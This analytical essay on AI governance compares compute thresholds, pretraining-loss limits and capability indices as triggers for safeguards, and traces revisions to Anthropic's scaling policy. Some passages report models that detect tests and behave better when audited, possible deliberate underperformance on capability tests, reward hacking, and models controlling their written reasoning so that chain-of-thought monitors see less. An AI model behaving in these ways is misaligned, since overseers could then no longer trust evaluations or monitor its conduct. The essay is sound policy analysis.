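More recent work suggests that developers can forecast many benchmark scores quite well if their methods stay the same. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. It also extrapolated better than the earlier approach of forecasting the loss first and then the score. A developer could use such a curve to plan its tests before training a larger model, but the curve may not hold if the ratio or the data changes, and it covers only abilities that somebody has thought to test.

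Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts how well AI agents will repair software, solve hacking challenges and do AI research, abilities that are closer to the dangerous ones. The method predicts a model's rating in a public contest between chatbots from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. For software repair at the start of 2026, Apollo forecast a score of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, so a forecast's accuracy depends on assuming the right level of elicitation.

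The choice of scale can also create apparent jumps. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one. A trigger that required new tests after every doubling of the time horizon would require too many in the first range and perhaps too few in the second.

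Other changes of pace are probably real. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the leading score on its capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks this trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the pace of a company's progress can change abruptly when its methods change, and neither the industry's trend nor the company's own scaling curve would predict when.

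### The proposal to limit loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for loss as a common measure. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict an enormous body of data. Progress in prediction should therefore lead to progress in abilities, including ones that nobody has tested for.

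Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text and averages the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T.

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It follows that e^(−L) is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of these probabilities.

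Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that was not in their training data. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the debate.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
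| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on training limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. Pachocki did not give a number, and OpenAI staff said afterwards that this was not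 yet a specific proposal.

This is the most severe kind of trigger, because a developer that reaches the limit must stop. It conflicts with Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude proxy should have light consequences. Pachocki's best defence is that dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has a test for them, so waiting for better evidence could mean waiting too long. Loss is also practical because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

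*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, those drops would take about 17 and 28 months. If the acceleration is real, companies have very little time to agree on a limit in that range.

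The exact speed is uncertain, since only a few models have appeared since February. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times the old rate, and says that scores on the capability index did not speed up by nearly as much. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and newer models train on more code, so they might predict it better without being more capable overall.

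In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of models with downloadable weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the results. This makes it less likely that code alone explains OpenAI's curve, although OpenAI's models may differ from the ones Ivanov tested.

### Comparing losses between companies

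Loss per token is not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, so it is not a suitable unit for a common limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a 1,000-character passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.57. The loss per character is 0.20 for both.

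The tokeniser problem has a simple solution, but differences in test data are harder to resolve because each company would have to measure its models on the same text. In the AI Futures Project's response, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could prepare a shared test set fairly easily. The set would have to include more than code if the limit is meant to represent general ability.

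On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The decline was about 0.020 a year over the first period and 0.043 a year over the second, so progress roughly doubled in speed. Only this change in pace, not the loss values, can be compared with OpenAI's. It is much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, which is a reason not to treat OpenAI's acceleration as an industry-wide trend.

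### What a limit on loss would leave out

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what post-training adds. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Over that time, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Kaplan replied by comparing four OpenAI models, using the figures below, which 机器之心 reports. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

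| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on pretraining loss. The study fitted the index scores of 19 reasoning models to the pretrained model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best models with downloadable weights. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed of 35% to 75%. Progress could be faster than estimated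 under an actual limit, because developers would move staff and compute from pretraining to post-training.

Loss also has no clear link to any particular danger. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that loss cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other software, and prefers testing how models behave in isolated environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki admits to not knowing what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. This makes loss unsuitable for choosing safeguards, because new hacking skills, for example, would require quite different measures from those needed for biological weapons.

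A developer could also make a model seem less capable than it is by raising its loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler version. Kaplan adds that such changes cost a company almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss.

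### Would a limit make development safer?

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's greater worry is that a limit would encourage companies to apply very intense reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. If a reward is badly designed, this training can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways, and Anthropic uses thousands of separate training environments, any of which could have this flaw.

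As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went into post-training together. Automated audits scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67. This is weak support for the claim. There are only four models, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being audited.

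Some evidence also supports Pachocki. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that better pretraining can also improve monitors. That may be true, but even a better monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Neither company has shown that its preferred route to a given ability is safer, yet a limit on loss alone would favour one of the two.

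Larsen and colleagues expect a limit to have another side effect, which they call overhang. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them, so progress could catch up very quickly if somebody stole the methods or a company abandoned the agreement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has a similar concern. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone would be enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human.

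They still support the proposal. They think a delay is valuable even if faster progress follows, unless that faster progress does more harm than the extra time did good. Companies might also lift the limit only gradually, or never. They see the lack of limits on post-training as a reason to add them, since a first agreement would give companies something to amend. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, which Pachocki did not specify. They would support the agreement much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

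This argument is persuasive as a case for slowing development as a whole. It is less persuasive as a way to decide when a particular model needs stricter safeguards, because a model can become much more dangerous without any change in its loss. It is also unclear what would justify lifting the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If the conditions for lifting a limit can't be met, it would become either permanent or meaningless.

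### A capability index as a trigger

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including a composite capability index. The summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a simple form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

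where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 180 would score 95%. At that point the benchmark is nearly saturated, but the index can still distinguish stronger models if it includes harder benchmarks. It can also place a model that has taken only some of the tests.

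An index reflects post-training, so it would correct the main fault of a loss limit. Kaplan also considers an index harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to detect the lie.

The index could replace effective compute in a scale-up rule. A developer might run full tests after every gain of five index points since the last fully tested model. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimated trend of 16.6 points a year, which would mean a test about every three and a half months. Anthropic reports scores of 169.9 for Fable 5, 174.6 for Fable 5.1 and 177.4 for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had fully tested Fable 5, the rule would not have required full tests of Fable 5.1 but would have required them for Opus 5.5.

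However, five points is a small gap to measure. Epoch AI gives a range of 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5, a spread equivalent to almost six months of progress. Results also depend on elicitation. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings but OpenAI's with public ones, so its chart doesn't compare the companies fairly. And the score is available later than the loss, because the developer has to finish at least some post-training first.

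An index also averages over many subjects, so a model trained on exceptional biology data might be dangerous in that field but have an ordinary overall score. A regulator that used the index to select models for closer testing would need another way to find specialised models.

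## How can each trigger be gamed?

A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with half the compute has adapted lawfully, and would probably have done so without any trigger. A developer that splits a training run between two firms, or chooses tests that its model will probably fail, is avoiding the trigger, because it changes the measurement but not the danger. Developers can also rewrite the rule or persuade lawmakers to do so. Regulators can respond to adaptation by updating the threshold and to avoidance by measuring better, but rewriting has to be addressed by controlling who may change the rule and when.

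### Fixed compute thresholds

Dean Ball's 2024 argument in Hyperdimensional focuses on how developers would adapt to compute thresholds. Ball compares these thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking law that regulates banks more strictly once their assets pass a certain size. A bank can stay below that size only by giving up growth, and firms generally want to grow. Developers, by contrast, already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less of it.

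The contrast holds for a single model but less well for a whole company. A leading developer that halves the compute needed for one model will often use the saved compute to train a better one, and Ball accepts that such developers aim for massive scale. The argument applies best to companies content to match what others can already do.

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop training just below it. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cuts the run to 9 × 10^24 loses 18% of its compute. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, it makes up the loss in about two months. A developer that had planned to use 10^26 FLOP would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute to stay below the same threshold, and would fall about two years behind. Stopping short therefore sacrifices little capability only for models that would barely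 have crossed the threshold.

A developer could also train several models below the threshold and merge them. Ball describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used very little extra compute to combine open models into one that scored higher than any of them. The EU's counting rules probably cover merging within one company, because they include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Dividing the work between companies is harder to catch. If one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. But the second firm has used less than a third of the original compute, so under the European Commission's guidelines it would not normally count as the provider of a new model. If the Commission found out, it could still designate the model.

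*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute such techniques can save. Using one trained model to help train another can cut it by up to about tenfold. Model expansion, which means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, saves 20–76%. Running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation can usually make up for about a hundredfold less training compute. This last method is expensive for a company with millions of customers, because every answer costs more. It is more practical for someone with a few very valuable questions, such as an attacker or the developer's own researchers.

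Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to add the savings back when they calculate a model's total. This is right in principle, but the estimated savings vary too widely to show reliably whether a model crosses a threshold. If an expanded model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a 20% saving would make it equivalent to 6.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, while a 76% saving would make it equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25, twice the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that their figures come from experiments with other purposes. An early draft of California's SB 1047 instead covered any model that performed similarly to one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have dealt with every compute-saving trick, but it would have required the capability tests that a compute threshold is meant to postpone. Legislators dropped it from the final bill.

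The developer also makes many of the judgements behind the compute total. It estimates how fully it used its chips and decides which runs count as failed experiments, which the EU leaves out.

If developers were limiting training compute to stay below a threshold, there would be unusually many models just below it and unusually few just above it. Nobody appears to have published evidence of such a cluster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) says its forecast might be too high because the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but it does not report observing this. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because many companies keep their compute secret and outside estimates are often too rough to separate 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster would also be hard to interpret, because developers have reason to limit compute anyway.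 For example, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but the wish to save money could explain that.

### Scale-up multipliers

Under a multiplier, the developer chooses the baseline and calculates the ratio. Comparing each model with the previous release lets small steps add up unnoticed, which is why Anthropic counted from the last model it had fully tested. But every full test resets the count, so a developer could run a hurried test at 3.9x, find nothing, and not have to test again until a model reached 15.6x the original baseline. The multiplier therefore works only if something else guarantees the quality of each test.

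Effective compute is even harder to check, because Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets using weights it chose itself. In the earlier example, a model's gain is worth 6x in biology and 2x elsewhere. If the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale, the model reaches 4x only when biology has at least 63% of the weight. With equal weights, which would be easy to defend as fair, the result is about 3.5x and no test is due. There is no public sign that Anthropic chose weights to avoid a test. But the fourfold rule did not require it to publish them, so an outsider could not have told a careful estimate from a convenient one. A limit on pretraining loss can also be gamed, because a developer can worsen a model's loss without making the model less capable.

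### Capability tests

A developer can get a low score on a capability test by testing badly, for example by allowing the model too few attempts, withholding useful tools or setting a short time limit. Poor elicitation can also be unintentional. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer tested badly out of haste or in bad faith.

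The choice of tests matters as much as the effort put into them. Suppose a developer uses five tests and the model has an independent 80% chance of passing each. A trigger that requires a pass on all five fires 33% of the time, while one that requires a single pass fires more than 99.9% of the time. When every test must be passed, adding tests makes the trigger less likely to fire. A developer can justify this stricter condition by arguing that an attacker needs all five skills, but that assumes the attacker has none of them already.

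Training can also make a capability test score a poor measure of danger. Training a model on questions like those in the test may raise its score without making it more useful to an attacker, which causes a false alarm. Refusal training lowers the score but does not remove the knowledge. Testers therefore need to know what the model was trained on and have access to a version that does not refuse.

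Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the motive for lenient testing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and do the public little good, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Even so, his admission, made while defending the company, suggests that a harsher consequence can bias the measurement.

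A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. During 2025, testers saw models remark in their written reasoning that a task looked like an evaluation. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not guarantee that it would always be able to make a strong case against sabotage by its models, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In the company's audits of four recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 behaved best but was also the most aware that it was being tested. Those audits concern conduct, but a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks them if it can tell it is being tested.

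### Rewriting the rule

A company that writes its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic's record is the easiest to examine because the company publishes a changelog with its reasons.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and copy itself without help leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability would not require level 3 safeguards |
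| March 2025 | One AI research threshold becomes two, numbered 4 and 5 | To clarify which abilities need more than level 3 safeguards |
| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal the weights, and the main danger lies elsewhere |
| February 2026 | The commitment to pause regardless of rivals goes; a single research threshold remains | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful may set the pace |
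| May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel weapons | To follow the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | The research threshold excludes a steady pace of progress that depends on AI help | A steady trend may simply continue |

Some policy changes followed small breaches. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy set the interval at six months. The company said the delay had produced better tests, which is plausible, and the breach was trivial. But the episode shows that a company can easily resolve a breach by extending the deadline.

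Anthropic's version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, numbered its thresholds confusingly. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher crossed research threshold 4, which required only level 3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Threshold 5, a dramatic acceleration of progress, required security against state hackers. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it had found that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. This removed a useful protection, since a company that writes a test before it has the model cannot fit the test to the result.

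Threshold 4 lasted less than a year. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold, and on 24 February version 3.0 of its policy removed it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company no longer commits to making the written case that crossing the threshold would have required. The timing looks bad, but the public did not lose all the information. Anthropic had already published a sabotage report for its newest model, and its new Risk Reports may contain similar analysis.

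The security change came in the same month that Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards. Earlier versions of the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and defines them as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, so the standard stopped covering the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic considered jailbreaks a more likely route to widespread misuse, which is probably true, though one employee who put the weights online could have the same effect. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that stopping employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. His account supports the suspicion that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could achieve.

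Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy caused the most serious dispute. Anthropic said its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low. Longer studies did not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models had appeared by the time those studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

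Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to thezvi, people relied on Anthropic's promises, and breaking them makes future trust and coordination harder. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions and had an escape clause, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

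Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's escape clause broadened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. thezvi points out that version 3.0 goes further, because Anthropic may now cross a threshold first.

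thezvi thinks abandoning the commitment openly was better than quietly breaking it later, and Williams and Freund largely agree. They were particularly concerned at first about losing the pause commitment, although they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also fear that other companies may weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports. On this evidence, the old promise offered less protection than it seemed to, and the rewrite mostly damaged confidence in Anthropic's future promises.

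OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopt such clauses, each can cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

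A revision can make a rule stricter in some cases and weaker in others. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has covered weapons about as destructive as COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold now includes a model that could replace those experts for a weapon comparable to COVID-19. It no longer covers a model that could greatly help an expert team with a far more destructive weapon but could not replace the key specialist.

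Legal thresholds can change too, though more slowly and in public. The law firm Pinsent Masons saw a case for either raising or lowering the EU's compute threshold. Raising it would fit the EU's wish to reduce regulatory burdens, while lowering it would account for DeepSeek having shown other developers how to manage with less compute.

### Remedies

Outside evaluators are the most direct way to address weak testing, provided they can choose their own tests and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions are justified. But it selects the reviewers itself, with the approval of the trust that elects much of its board, and only has to use them in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund would like Anthropic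 to help create more organisations that can do this work.

Changes to a safety framework are easier to spot when the developer publishes an account of them. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Employees can provide another check if they see the full evidence. Anthropic weakened this check in July 2026, when it stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

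A regulator can calculate the compute used in a declared training run in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's size and data, then ask the developer to explain any large difference. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, also examines the separate problem of finding undeclared runs. For these, the regulator has no figures from the developer to compare and must look for signs that the chips are in use.

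Penalties for false statements give developers a reason to report honestly. The EU can fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Such penalties suit compute figures, which investigators can check against a developer's records. They do much less to deter poor capability tests, because a developer that tests a model carelessly and reports the score accurately has made no false statement.

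## Which models did the compute triggers catch, and which did they miss?

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The total must be higher now, since xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the largest models of 2026 came later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. The EU chose its threshold to catch the models of a handful of companies, and it now catches dozens of models. It is harder to tell whether the threshold catches the right ones, because the companies with the strongest models usually keep their training compute secret.

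### Estimating secret totals

If a developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as Meta and DeepSeek do, anyone can calculate the pretraining compute fairly accurately. For most other leading models, Epoch AI has to infer it from hardware, cost or performance. Epoch expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, its "likely" estimates within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates within a factor of 30. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both thresholds.

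Estimates for 2026 models are often rougher still. The forum post *my picture of the present in ai* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that each company used 300 megawatts of computing for its training run, or about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which together could perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That speed assumes the chips work with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, they would perform about half as many operations a second.

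One forecaster has had to revise such a guess sharply. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, with new assumptions about the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

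Nesov now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Both sets of assumptions are plausible, yet they put the models on opposite sides of the American threshold.

Companies occasionally disclose information about a model's training compute. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates unless it gives another basis. "Published counts" means a calculation from the developer's parameter and token figures.

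| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Leaked details | Above | Below |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Speculative | Probably above | Probably below |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | Probably above | Probably below |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Published counts | Below | Below |
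| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published counts | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published counts | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | V3's total plus estimated reinforcement learning | Below | Below |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4–5 × 10^26 | Inferred from hardware | Above | Above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3 × 10^25 | Rough estimate; Anthropic confirms only that it is below 10^26 | Probably above | Below |
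| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Over 10^26 | Rough inference, no official figure | Above | Probably above |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Inferred from hardware | Above | Above |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | No firm figure | Probably above | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Published counts plus later training | Below | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 2025–2026 | 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised assumptions | Probably above | Probably below |
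| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10^27 | Guess from power supply | Above | Probably above |

### Misses and false alarms at 10^25

Every DeepSeek model in the table is below the EU threshold, and none is close enough for a small counting error to change that. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with Llama's 74%, and about the same as Llama on general knowledge.

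This does not prove that DeepSeek-V3 was dangerous. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the company described a year later as comparable to GPT-5. OpenAI had already applied its safeguards for High biological capability to GPT-5 as a precaution. If DeepSeek's comparison extends to biology, anyone could download a model with similar abilities that was trained with two-fifths of the compute set by the EU's threshold. It may not, because DeepSeek chose the benchmarks and they mostly measured reasoning, coding and tool use. But the threshold is meant to get such models tested, and it gave no reason to test V3.2.

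The European Commission could still designate V3.2, and would have easily noticed it because DeepSeek's release was public and widely discussed. A similar model that a company used only internally would be much harder to find.

Llama 3.1 405B looks like a false alarm, at least for biological weapons. Meta asked small teams to plan a fictitious attack, some with the model and some with only the internet, and found that the model made no significant difference. But Meta had to test the model to learn this, and a screen is meant to prompt such tests. The false alarm would have been expensive if crossing 10^25 FLOP had automatically required the full safeguards. Meta also couldn't have applied some of those safeguards, because the weights were public.

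A compute threshold that caught GPT-4 was useful in 2023, because GPT-4 was the most capable public model when OpenAI released it and nobody then had much experience of testing such models. By late 2026, catching GPT-4 would have been a false alarm, since far more capable models had been trained with less compute. A regulator that still gave the same attention to every model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would spend much of its time on models about which there was little left to learn.

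### What crossed 10^26

By these estimates, no developer released a model above 10^26 FLOP while President Biden's executive order was in force. Grok 3 was probably the first, and xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The threshold still had some use, because the order also covered training, and xAI must have been training Grok 3 during the order's last months. For most of the time the order was in force, though, the threshold applied only to plans for future models.

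GPT-4.5 followed later that month. OpenAI rated it medium risk under the first version of its framework, which allowed models with that rating to be released without the stricter safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two totals would have caught GPT-4.5, which OpenAI considered less dangerous, and missed GPT-5. OpenAI has published neither figure, so it is uncertain whether 10^26 lies between them.

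A law that based safeguards on compute would have required stricter safeguards for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-5, which needed them more. If a law instead used compute to select models for testing, it would have been reasonable to catch GPT-4.5, since it was one of the largest models yet trained and its abilities were uncertain in advance. The possible failure would be missing GPT-5, which needed the tests more. OpenAI tested GPT-5 anyway under its own framework, but the law would have contributed nothing to that.

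A disclosure by Anthropic suggests that GPT-5 was not an isolated case. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. McCandlish said that publishing this would help competitors, but that the issue had become too important to keep secret.

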